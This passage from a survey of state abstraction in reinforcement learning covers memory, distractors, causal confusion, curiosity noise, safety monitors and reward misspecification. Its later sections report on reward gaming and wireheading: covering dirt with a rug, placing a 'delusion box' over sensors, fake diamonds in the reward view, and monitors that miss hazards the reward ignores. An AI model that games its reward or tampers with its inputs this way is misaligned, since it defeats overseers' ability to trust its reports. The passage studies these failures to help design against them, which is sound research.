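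The abstraction adds a loss that grows with the differences between merged states, the number of abstract states and roughly the square of the planning horizon, so the differences have to be very small. The proof also assumes that merged states have equal rewards and that the agent keeps returning to every state, whatever it does. Similar Q* values were enough for planning in the previous section, but they aren't enough here. Starre and colleagues cite an earlier counterexample in which R-MAX loses its guarantee under the approximate Q* rule. The two dead ends fail the approximate model rule too, because moving right reaches the goal from one but not from the other.

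### Memory and beliefs

Restoring a fact that φ discarded is usually the easiest remedy. In the corridor, one extra bit that distinguishes A from B raises the reward to 1. The remedies below are for cases where restoring the fact is impossible or would make the state too large.

Acting at random requires no memory, but finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, according to a proof cited in *Learning Policies with External Memory*. The paper also notes that memoryless policies often do fairly well in practice, and that some learning algorithms find good ones even where Q-learning performs poorly.

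Remembering one step raises the reward in the corridor from 0.91 to 0.95. No amount of memory can recover the last 0.05, because the agent has nothing to remember when it makes its first move. Memory also increases the number of possible inputs. With 10 abstract states and 4 actions, each remembered step multiplies that number by up to 40, so three steps turn 10 inputs into as many as 640,000. In the four-state example by Allen and colleagues from the first section, no fixed number of steps is enough. A recurrent neural network, which carries memory from one step to the next, can learn what to keep, but it has to learn this in addition to the task.

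A belief state is a more systematic summary of the past. It gives the probability of being in each raw state, given everything the agent has done and observed. After action a and observation o, the agent updates its belief b with

$$b'(s')\;\propto\;P(o\mid s')\sum_{s}T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s),$$

and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the agent's wheels slip, so that a move toward the goal fails 20 per cent of the time. The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B, moves right and doesn't reach the goal. From A this had a probability of 0.2, and from B it was certain, so the new beliefs are 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.17 for A and 0.83 for B. The agent should now try left. If that fails too, the two beliefs are equal again.

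The belief contains everything in the history that helps predict what comes next, so it is Markov even though the observations aren't. But the agent has to know or learn the transition and observation probabilities for states that it never sees directly. Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, call such methods "notoriously expensive". Singh and colleagues point out that these methods usually assume the number of states is known and can require a lot of data and computation. They add that a problem with finitely many states becomes one with infinitely many possible beliefs, and that anything the agent learns about how to act is wasted until the estimates are accurate.

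Some agents can look for the missing information before they act. The block-moving robot by Whitehead and Ballard can shift one of its markers to another block. It has to learn where to look at the same time as it learns the task, even though each depends on the other. Their algorithm starts with the simplest versions of the task and builds on them, but it relies on every action having a predictable result. With only two markers, the robot also can't solve a problem in which one decision depends on three blocks.

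### Changing the training

Designers who train an agent in a simulator can use facts that the finished agent won't receive. They can give these facts to a part of the system used only during training, such as a network that estimates how good each situation is. In the corridor, this network can give A and B separate values, which makes the training signal less noisy. The finished agent still can't tell A and B apart, so without memory it earns at most 0.91.

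Copying a fully informed teacher has another drawback. The teacher always moves right from A and left from B, so a student that sees both as the same input learns to choose each direction half the time. Giving the student memory doesn't help by itself, because the teacher never makes a wrong move and so never demonstrates what to do after one. The student can learn to reverse if it also acts for itself during training while the teacher supplies the correct action at each step, and it then earns 0.95.

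A different problem arises when the sensors deliver everything the agent needs, but a neural network that learns φ throws some of it away. Allen and colleagues designed a training objective in 2021 to prevent this. They assume that each observation, such as a camera image, can come from only one underlying state. Their objective combines two tests on pairs of abstract states:

1. Given two consecutive abstract states, a network has to predict which action the agent took between them.
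2. Given two abstract states, another network has to decide whether they were really consecutive or came from shuffled data.

φ preserves the Markov property if, for every policy that acts on the abstract states, both tests can be done as well from those states as from the original observations. The first test, predicting the action, isn't enough by itself. In the paper's four-state example, the action can always be predicted from the abstract states, even though φ merges two states that lead to different places. Neither test requires rewards or predictions of whole images. The first test also rules out a φ that maps everything to the same output, since the action would then be impossible to predict. A network that only has to predict its own next abstract state, by contrast, can succeed by making all of them the same.

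Allen and colleagues tried the objective on a 6 × 6 grid in which the agent receives a noisy image of its position. Agents trained on the learned features did as well on average over 300 runs as agents that received the true coordinates. Training with only the first test worked about equally well, so this experiment doesn't show that the second is needed in practice. On a set of simulated control tasks with camera images, adding the objective to a leading method of the time made learning faster on four tasks and slower on one. Final performance was usually the same.

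The guarantee requires the conditions to hold exactly, but training can only satisfy them approximately. It also doesn't cover facts missing from the observation. If the images of A and B differ by a few pixels, the objective favors a φ that separates them, but it can't help if the images are identical.

### Dangers that the reward ignores

A representation can pass every test described so far and still hide a danger. Suppose the vacuuming robot can pull an iron off an ironing board by driving over its cord, which trails across the floor. If the robot's reward depends only on dirt and the fall doesn't affect how the robot moves or cleans, φ can merge states with and without the cord, just as it could merge occupied and empty rooms in the earlier example. The best policy for that reward may then drive over the cord.

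Adding a safety limit later doesn't solve this if the limit uses the same merged states. Suppose an abstract state contains 100 floor cells, one of which has the cord. A model that weights the cells equally gives a 1 per cent chance of being on the cord, which might pass a limit of 5 per cent. But if the robot's usual route goes through that cell, the robot crosses the cord on every trip.

Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, use a one-sided rule instead of an average. Their abstraction may label a safe state unsafe, but it must never label a visited unsafe state safe. The rule is stricter about missed dangers because they may cause accidents, whereas a false alarm may cause a detour.

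A program builds the abstraction by looking for the smallest set of boxes in the state space that covers every unsafe state the agent has visited. The boxes may also cover some safe states, up to a limit that the designer sets. A lower limit usually requires more boxes and so a larger model. The program later merges neighbouring regions only if they have the same label and similar transition probabilities. As a result, large safe areas are represented by a few abstract states, while the area around known dangers keeps more detail.

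If the agent is too likely to reach an unsafe state in the merged model, another program extracts a small part of the model that demonstrates the problem. The agent then practises in a simulation of that part, where it is penalised for reaching an unsafe state. In Ji and Filieri's preliminary experiments, this reduced safety violations during exploration by an average of 40.3 per cent compared with standard Q-learning and DQN, with similar rewards.

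The rule counts every unvisited state as safe, so the agent has to enter an unsafe state once before the abstraction can mark it. Something also has to detect that the state was unsafe, and the method assumes that the state stays unsafe. A cord that lies in a different place each day would break that assumption.

A monitor that watches the trained agent can have the same blind spots. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) presents one that predicts safety violations from the agent's Q-values alone, so it works with any type of input. Much like Hutter's construction in the previous section, it rounds each of the agent's learned Q-values up to a multiple of a chosen width d and merges states whose rounded values match for every action. A standard machine learning model then learns from test episodes, labelled safe or unsafe, which abstract states tend to precede a violation.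 On three benchmark problems, the monitor predicted violations accurately about halfway through an episode, with few false alarms.

Zolfagharian and colleagues argue that the monitor can treat states with the same Q-values as identical because they look identical to the agent. This works if danger affects the reward. For example, if a collision ends the episode, the agent loses all later rewards, so the Q-values fall as a collision becomes more likely. But the cord doesn't change the robot's rewards, so accurate Q-values are the same with and without it, and reducing d doesn't help. The monitor could catch the danger only if it happened to coincide with some other pattern in the Q-values. To detect the cord reliably, the monitor needs an input that shows it, such as its own camera image.

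## When does hiding an input help?

The monitor in the ironing-board example needed an extra input, but some agents do better with fewer. An input can do harm in three ways. It may have no bearing on the task, so that the agent wastes data learning to ignore it. It may accompany the right action in training without being the reason for that action. And if the agent earns a bonus for surprising observations, an unpredictable input can hold its attention indefinitely. Deleting the input sometimes solves these problems, but it can also remove something the agent needs. (Designers also hide inputs to change an agent's motives, which a later section covers.)

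### Distractors

A distractor is an input that varies but doesn't affect the task, like the wall colour in the grid example. Ten yes-or-no distractors would make a table 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times larger. A neural network doesn't store a separate entry for each state, but it starts with random weights on every input, so it needs data to learn to ignore a distractor. Until then, it may act differently in two situations that differ only in the distractor.

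A distractor can also take on new values as the agent improves. This may be why the simulated hopper in Kim and Ha's experiments learned faster without its horizontal position. Hopping works the same way at 20 metres from the start as at 2 metres, but an agent that has never got past 2 metres has no training data from farther out. Some harmful inputs are not distractors, such as the count that hurt the spacecraft agents, which did describe the task.

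Camera images contain many distractors. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent walking past a pond. Only the agent's position matters, but the image also shows ducks, passers-by and changing light. Some methods learn φ by training a network to tell real transitions from made-up ones. The ducks help the network tell them apart, so it may create a separate abstract state for each combination of agent position and arrangement of ducks. With 20 positions and 1,000 arrangements, the agent would have to explore 20,000 states instead of 20.

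Efroni and colleagues avoid this by having the agent follow different sequences of actions and training a network to guess, from the final image, which one the agent followed. If two sequences end in the same place, the ducks can't help the network tell them apart, because ducks in this example don't respond to the agent's actions. The method then treats both endings as one state. The amount of data it needs depends on the number of positions, not the number of duck arrangements, although the proof requires the agent's actions to have almost fully predictable results.

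### Why the weather may still matter

The agent can't influence the ducks, but this alone doesn't make them safe to ignore. Suppose the vacuuming robot can also clean the balcony, which earns 1 on a dry day and −2 in the rain, because water gets into the motor. Staying inside earns 0, and it rains on 30 per cent of days. A robot that has the weather as an input goes out only on dry days and averages 0.7. Without that input, its best policy is to go out every day, which averages 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1.

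Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, call variables exogenous if the agent can't influence them. If x is the exogenous part of the state and e is the rest, their condition is

$$T(e',x'\mid e,x,a)=T(x'\mid x)\,T(e'\mid e,x,a).$$

The last factor contains x, so the weather may still change what the robot's actions do. Efroni and colleagues use a stricter condition,

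$$T(e',x'\mid e,x,a)=T(x'\mid x)\,T(e'\mid e,a),$$

and also assume that x has no effect on the task. Two states that differ only in x then meet the model rule, so φ can drop x. This covers the ducks but not the rain, which changes the reward for going out.

Exogenous variables can also slow learning by adding noise to the reward. Suppose the robot is penalised for all the dirt in the flat, and people bring in mud when it rains. A good action on a wet day may then get a lower reward than a bad one on a dry day, and the agent needs many trials to average out the difference. Dietterich and colleagues prove that if the reward is the sum of two parts, one of which depends only on x, the designer can subtract that part without changing the best policy, because no action affects it.

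How much this helps depends on the variance of the return. Var / (δε²) trials are enough to estimate a policy's expected return to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, 80 trials are enough if the robot's own work produces a variance of 1. If the weather independently adds a variance of 9, the number rises to 800.

Subtracting the exogenous part can also backfire. If the robot tends to earn more on the days when the weather lowers the reward, the two parts partly cancel out, and the total varies less than the robot's own part. The bound on the number of trials falls only if

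$$\mathrm{Var}(B_x)>-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(B_x,B_e),$$

where B_x and B_e are the returns from the exogenous part and from the rest. In a task that Dietterich and colleagues built to violate this condition, an agent with the exogenous part removed learned more slowly, as predicted.

They also built a simulator from five days of hourly records from a 105-cell mobile phone network. The agent sets the signal level at which a phone may switch to another frequency band, and its reward falls as the share of users with too little bandwidth rises. That share depends heavily on demand, which the agent can't control. With the estimated exogenous part of the reward removed, Q-learning converged in 165 steps. With the full reward, it had made 73 per cent of the improvement by then and needed another 90 steps. Both versions received the complete state, including the number of active users, so the gain came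 from a less noisy reward, not from hiding an input.

Dietterich and colleagues' program finds exogenous variables in recorded data by searching for combinations of inputs whose next values it can predict without knowing the agent's action or the rest of the state. In one test, it found exogenous combinations they hadn't known about. But a variable can also look exogenous because the recorded agent never tried the action that would change it. They leave open how an agent should explore to avoid such gaps in the data.

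### Learning to brake from the brake light

In imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert. The simplest version trains a network to predict the expert's action from what the expert observed. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates a weakness of this method with two networks that learn to drive. One receives an image of the road and the dashboard, including a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the brake light is on.

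Suppose a recording has 600 frames, and the driver brakes for a pedestrian in 30 consecutive frames. A rule that brakes whenever the light is already on gets 598 frames right. It misses the first frame of braking, when the light is still off, and the first frame after braking, when the light is still on. On the road, the light comes on only if the network brakes, so a network that follows this rule never brakes. The frame that mattered was the one in which the driver reacted to the pedestrian, but it was only 1/600 of the training data.

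de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in five tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), the hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They added the expert's previous action to the observation, either as an extra number or as a symbol on the screen. With the original observations, the agents' rewards approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. With the extra input, agents needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings but earned lower scores when they played.

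The paper also cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained driving agents in a realistic video game with and without the car's past positions:

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

Deleting past positions also removes useful information, such as the car's speed. De Haan and colleagues instead let the agent find out which inputs to use. They train one network with random subsets of its inputs blanked, then run it in the environment with different subsets blanked and compare the total rewards. Thirty inputs have about a billion subsets, so the method estimates each input's contribution separately instead of trying every subset.

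This method identified the correct inputs within tens of episodes in MountainCar and the hopper. For the Atari games, another network first had to compress the screen into 30 or 50 features. The method works best when each feature describes one thing. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's inputs with one another, the reward fell from −137 to −145.

More recent work describes the problem as confounding by a hidden common cause. A hazard on the road makes the driver brake, which turns on the light, so the light is linked to later braking. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) both treat causal confusion as a special case of such confounding. *GABRIL* (2025) uses human gaze during training to reduce causal confusion.

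Designers can also hide an input only part of the time. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a driving network that the self-driving car company Waymo trained on about 60 days of expert driving. Its inputs include a map, the traffic lights, nearby vehicles and a trail of the car's own positions over the past eight seconds. A network given the trail may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down, and it would then never stop when driving by itself. Bansal and colleagues therefore removed the trail from half of the training examples, leaving only the current position, so that the network had to learn from other inputs as well.

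They then ran the finished system in 20 simulated scenarios with and without stop signs, and in another 20 with and without other vehicles, and it behaved correctly in all of them. But every version they compared had the trail removed from half of its examples, so the experiments don't show how much removing it contributed. When de Haan and colleagues tried a similar method, it helped in MountainCar, the hopper and one of the three Atari games, but worked less well than their own method in MountainCar and the hopper.

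### Following the wrong paddle

Learning by trial and error offers some protection against the brake-light mistake, because the agent acts for itself during training. If it brakes only when the light is on, it crashes and its reward falls. But trial and error doesn't help against a correlation that holds whatever the agent does.

In Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down with a small delay. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation above 99 per cent between the vertical positions of the ball and that paddle. An agent can therefore play well by tracking the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

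They discovered this with agents whose decisions a person can read. One component lists the objects on the screen and their properties, and another computes relations between the objects, such as distances. A decision tree then chooses an action from these named concepts. In Pong, the tree based its choice on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The ball flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable input than the ball.

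To test the finding, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent's paddle invisible while it continued to play. The scores of both the readable agents and ordinary deep networks fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influence a network's choice, had not revealed this dependence on the opponent's paddle, because they marked the ball and both paddles.

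New agents trained without the opponent in their list of objects could play both versions of Pong. They couldn't aim away from an opponent they couldn't see, but they won with steep shots that this opponent rarely returns. Against a better opponent, they might lose more points. The inputs worth hiding also differ between games. Colour is irrelevant in Pong, but in MsPacman it distinguishes vulnerable ghosts from dangerous ones.

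*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) extends this kind of test to more than 224 variations of over 33 Atari games. Most variations make the game simpler, so a person should do at least as well as before. If an agent's score drops, it was probably relying on a shortcut that the variation removed.

### A television in the maze

In some tasks, rewards are so rare that an agent may never find one by chance. Designers can then add a curiosity bonus for observations that the agent fails to predict. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define it as

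$$r_t=-\log p\bigl(\varphi(x_{t+1})\mid x_t,a_t\bigr),$$

where x is an observation and p is the probability that the agent's model gave to what came next. In a corridor, the bonus shrinks as the model improves, and the agent moves on. But suppose a television switches to one of eight channels at random. Even a perfect model can give each channel a probability of only 1/8, so every switch earns −ln(1/8) ≈ 2.1, however often the agent has watched.

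Burda and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with the only reward at a goal in the room farthest from the start. Agents without a bonus never found the goal, while agents with one typically learned to reach it every time. When the team added a television and an action that changes the channel, learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long training. The team hadn't seen this problem in ordinary games and built the maze to demonstrate it.

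The φ in the formula is the input to the bonus, and the policy can use a different representation. A designer can therefore hide the television from the bonus without hiding it from the policy. Burda and colleagues compared several choices of φ and found that raw pixels worked badly, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the prediction errors.

Another choice is to train φ to predict the agent's actions, as in Allen and colleagues' first test. The resulting features can leave out things that change by themselves, like the ducks. But *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that a noisy TV can still distract an agent that holds the remote control, because the agent's own actions change the picture. Efroni and colleagues show that these features can also leave out things the agent does control, and so merge places it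 should explore separately.

Hiding inputs can create a noisy television. Burda and colleagues point out that predictable events look random to a model that lacks the relevant information. For example, if the vacuuming robot's model doesn't receive the washing machine's settings, the robot may keep earning a bonus for watching the machine start and stop.

Later work has mostly changed the bonus instead of hiding the input. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) rewards surprises that are themselves unusual, but in its maze test the television still produced the largest bonus. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) calls the problem unsolved and rewards improvement in the model's predictions rather than prediction errors, an idea that dates to 1991. Random channels never become easier to predict, so the agent gets no bonus for watching them, and the designer doesn't have to know in advance which inputs are noise.

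### Before deleting an input

The easiest check, which requires no training, is to look for pairs of situations that differ only in the input and ask whether the same action is right in both. A dry balcony and a rainy one fail this check because they call for different actions. The designer should also ask whether the input affects future reward, because merging states that share only a best action can mislead a learner, as the example with L and R showed.

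The next step is to check whether the deleted input can be inferred from the remaining ones, for instance by training a network to predict it. Masking the dashboard may achieve little if the driving network also receives recent video frames, which show that the car is slowing down. Delfosse and colleagues found that removing computed relations, such as distances, significantly affected neural network agents in only one of nine games, because a network can recompute these relations from the objects' positions. Agents with decision trees, which can't recompute them, got worse in six games.

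The end-of-episode signal can also reveal hidden information. When Burda and colleagues trained agents without the game's reward, they removed this signal too. With the signal, an agent whose only reward is 1 for each step it stays alive can get a high score in Breakout.

If an agent already exists, the designer can change only the input in question and see whether the agent's actions change, as in the tests with the stop signs and the invisible paddle. This shows whether the agent relies on the input but not whether a new agent would need it. Kim and Ha's scrambling test could therefore have led a designer to keep the hopper's position input, even though it was harmful. To see whether the input is needed, the designer has to train new agents with and without it, using several random seeds.

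Those agents then have to be tested by letting them act, because scoring them on recorded data can rank them in the wrong order. Bansal and colleagues found that the simplest version of ChauffeurNet predicted the expert's path more accurately than the final version on 10,000 recorded examples. But in 20 simulated scenarios that started with the car off course, the simplest version never recovered, while the final version always did.

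Average results can conceal rare failures. Suppose the balcony is icy on one day in 200, and the designer wants to delete the outdoor temperature. A test over 100 random days has a 61 per cent chance of including no icy days, and the test would need 598 days for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The designer can test more efficiently by starting a set of simulations on icy days and reporting their results separately. If the agent without the temperature goes out on the ice, the designer should keep the input, even if deleting it raises the average.

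## What happens when the reward is computed from the designer's features?

In the first section, a robot whose reward came only from its dirt sensor vacuumed around people it could see. When a reward is built from a few features, an agent can also receive it for outcomes that only resemble the intended one.

### A rug over the dirt

Suppose a ceiling camera films the floor, and the only feature the reward function receives from it is whether any dirt is visible. The robot loses 1 unit of reward when dirt is visible, 0.2 for the effort of cleaning up a spill, and 0.05 for the effort of pulling a rug over it.

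| Robot's choice | Penalty for visible dirt | Effort | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean up the spill | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cover it with the rug | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The best policy is to cover the spill. The argument has four steps:

1. Apart from effort, the reward depends only on φ.
2. φ gives the same output for a clean floor and for a spill under a rug.
3. Every reward function over φ therefore pays the same for both.
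4. The agent chooses whichever takes less effort.

Changing the penalty doesn't help. With a penalty of 100 instead of 1, the reward for covering the spill is still 0.15 higher than for cleaning it up, and with a penalty below 0.05 the robot does nothing. The aliasing is in the reward instead of the policy. The robot may know exactly where the dirt is, and better sensors don't change the reward it receives.

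Each remedy attacks a different part of the argument:

| Remedy | What it changes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh the dust bag | φ now separates the two outcomes | The robot can tip out the dust and vacuum it up again |
| Fine the robot 0.2 for moving the rug | The reward no longer depends only on φ and effort | The robot can use a newspaper |
| Fasten the rug to the floor | Covering the spill is no longer cheaper | The robot can push the sofa over it |
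| Train the robot to copy a human cleaner | The robot no longer looks for the cheapest option | It won't find better methods than the person's |

With the same reward function, the outcome also depends on the environment. Suppose dirt creeps out from under the rug, so the robot has to cover it again at every step. With γ = 0.9, the total penalty for covering is now 0.05 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.5, so the robot does better by cleaning once, for a penalty of 0.2.

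The reward function alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a reward over observations is good. The designer also has to know every other way the agent could produce the same observations, which is difficult if the agent plans far ahead and sees only part of the world. Even a wise judge with unlimited time couldn't score a completely black camera image, because it doesn't show why the room is dark. Two possible solutions are to judge whole histories instead of single images and to compute the reward from the agent's own model of the world. Both have problems, described below.

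### Valued attributes that the reward leaves out

A reward can also omit things people value beyond the intended task, such as quiet or clean air. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens to these omitted attributes. In its model, people want more of every attribute, but resources are too limited to increase them all. The reward rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest.

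They prove that if the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward includes, and earn more reward.

Their example is a system that recommends content. It affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and its total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers may add up to at most 100. The reward counts only revenue and engagement, because the other two are harder to measure. Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the system starts with high diversity and well-being:

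| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward rises throughout, but the total value rises at first and then falls below where it started. Someone who checked partway through would have concluded that the reward worked.

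The loss is limited here because the omitted attributes can't fall below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove when the loss has no limit. First, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Second, for any level of value, the feasible states that reach that level must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must be either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns typically satisfy this second condition. It fails if, for example, a unit of the rewarded attribute is always worth two units of the omitted one and uses the same resources, because the agent can then keep trading the omitted attribute for the rewarded one and people keep gaining.

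The model also assumes that lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources for the others. If the robot always makes the air cleaner when it removes dust from the floor, leaving air quality out of the reward may do no harm.

One remedy is to make the agent keep the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in reward is a real gain. In the example, this prevents the loss but leaves the system stuck at a value of 16, because the other two attributes already use all the remaining resources. Attributes that nobody has listed are also hard to protect.

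Another remedy is to change the reward over time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the value gained per unit of resource an attribute's sensitivity. Sensitivity starts at 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for the other two attributes, so it is right to reward the first pair at first. The total value rises as long as the agent makes small changes and doesn't waste resources. The designer has to step in when all four sensitivities are equal, which happens when each attribute is at 5. If the agent might waste resources, only switching it off immediately guarantees no loss.

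Combining the two remedies leads to the best state. The designer rewards one high-sensitivity attribute and one low-sensitivity attribute, and the agent keeps the rest fixed. Revenue and diversity go from 1 and 7 to 5 and 5, then engagement and well-being do the same, and the total reaches 20. But the designer has to know how much each attribute currently matters, including community well-being, which the designer left out of the reward because it is hard to measure.

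Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a reward over outcomes must contain to be safe with a very capable agent. Their lower bound has the form

$$\text{bits}\;\ge\;\frac{D}{p}.$$

Here p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. D grows with the gap between the value that counts as safe and the value such an agent would produce by maximising an arbitrary reward.

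If the safe value is 0.5, the arbitrary reward produces 0.001 and p is one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is not prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues reach impossible amounts by arguing that, for a coding agent, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe reward would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes in case some prove unattainable.

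These amounts are only illustrative. The proof also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome tells us nothing about the value of the others, but people who dislike one blackout usually dislike them all. A second version of the theorem allows groups of outcomes with the same value. Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely helps if the outcomes in a group tend to be attainable or unattainable together. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how well a reward learned from some outcomes generalizes to new ones.

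### Tasks that no reward over the state can express

Even with access to the full raw state, a reward function can't express every task. Suppose the robot passes the kitchen and the bathroom in turn and should vacuum exactly one of them, no matter which, on each round. The state records only which room the robot is in, and vacuuming doesn't affect where it goes next.

A policy's value is what it earns in the kitchen plus what it earns in the bathroom, so

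$$V(\text{both})+V(\text{neither})=V(\text{kitchen only})+V(\text{bathroom only}).$$

If the two acceptable policies are both optimal, with value V*, the right-hand side is 2V*. Neither policy on the left can have a value above V*, so both must have value V*. Any reward that makes the two acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the other two optimal as well.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) give an example with this structure in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They also describe an agent on a grid that may choose any direction but must always move in that direction. If the state is only the agent's coordinates, no reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all others.

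A reward function can express the vacuuming task if the state has one extra feature, a flag for whether the robot has already vacuumed a room on this round. In the bathroom, the robot then earns 1 for vacuuming if the flag is off and 1 for skipping the room if the flag is on. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that later work by Abel and colleagues resolved a counterexample of this kind with a simple procedure for constructing a richer state. The tasks a designer can specify therefore depend on the state representation, even when the original state is Markov.

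Given a task and an environment, Abel and colleagues' algorithm writes the requirements on the reward as linear inequalities and either finds a reward that meets them or reports that none exists. In tests on small random environments, typically with four states and three actions, nearly every setting included some tasks that no reward could express. The share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

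They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which flat the robot will clean may therefore have no suitable reward to give it. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) gives exact conditions, not just counterexamples, for when a reward can express three types of ranking over policies.

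### Tampering with the input

The robot with the rug changes the room but not the camera. It could also stick a photograph of a clean floor over the lens. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) describes a general version of this option, the delusion box, which comes from work by Ring and Orseau. A delusion box lets an agent run any program on its observations, including the reward, before it receives them.

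Ring and Orseau argue that an agent maximising reward will use the box. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the box existing, and r the average reward it can earn without the box, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P). Using it is therefore better whenever

$$P>\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

With r = 0.8, the agent uses the box once it is more than 83 per cent sure that the box exists, and it can become surer by exploring. There are similar arguments for agents that seek a goal defined by observations and for agents that try to predict their next observation. Hibbard notes that these arguments aren't complete proofs.

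In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) apply the idea to a chess program that receives a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately capable program tries to win, but they argue that a sufficiently capable one would modify its sensors to always report the maximum reward. This conclusion assumes that the agent can reach the sensors, can predict the effect of modifying them, chooses actions for the reward it will receive, and has no other action that yields as much reward.

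Engineers can target the first assumption by isolating the sensors and the reward program from the agent. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) doubt that this will keep working as agents become more capable, so they look for rewards that remove the motive to tamper. They define input tampering as changing the relationship between observations and task-relevant facts beyond what the designer intended. Designers usually intend an agent to be able to turn a camera, but not to put a picture in front of it. By this definition, the rug is a borderline case.

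In one example, an agent moves around a small grid with rocks and diamonds and should push the diamonds into a goal area. It sees only four nearby tiles, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. Each time the agent visits one special tile, a fake diamond is added to its view and stays there as the agent moves. The agent earns the most by filling all four tiles of its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

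Tampering hinders the agent if it uses the same camera to navigate, because the fake diamonds hide what is really there. A separate camera for the reward function removes this drawback. A designer who adds one to get a better view of the task may therefore strengthen the agent's motive to tamper with it.

### Rewards from histories and beliefs

A reward function that uses the whole history can distinguish a fake diamond from a real one by how the agent got it. Everitt and colleagues prove that a suitable history-based reward exists if some deterministic policy reliably does the task. The agent receives this reward only while it follows that policy. In the grid, it is rewarded for moving one step up, then some steps to the right, then stopping. But a designer who already knows the right steps could program them directly, so the proof shows that a solution exists without providing a useful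 one. A practical reward function would have to identify success however the agent achieved it.

Hibbard proposes computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. A robot that has pulled a rug over a spill believes the spill is still there, so its reward stays low. Covering the camera doesn't raise the reward either, because the robot knows why the picture looks clean.

He illustrates this with an environment of three yes-or-no variables that follow a nearly fixed pattern. The agent observes two of them and earns 1 for each correct guess of the third. It can also overwrite its own observations. One variable departs from the pattern 1 per cent of the time, so the agent needs to keep watching. After 50 steps without real observations, the chance that the pattern has run undisturbed is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. Overwriting its observations would make the agent's guesses worse,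 so it doesn't do so.

Hibbard demonstrates this with examples but doesn't prove it for agents in general. The designer also has to describe what the agent should value before the agent has learned its model of the world. In Hibbard's scheme, the designer writes a specification, such as a person's name and photograph, and a program looks for the matching part of the model, though the match may fail. Everitt and Hutter add that matching is especially difficult when the model is a neural network whose internal states people can't interpret.

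Everitt and colleagues also describe how retraining can break a reward function by changing the way the agent's model stores its beliefs. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that the floor is clean. One version of its model might store this as (0.9, 0.1), with "clean" first, and a retrained version might store it as (0.1, 0.9), with "clean" last. A reward function that uses only the first number would then favour a dirty floor, although nothing in the room has changed.

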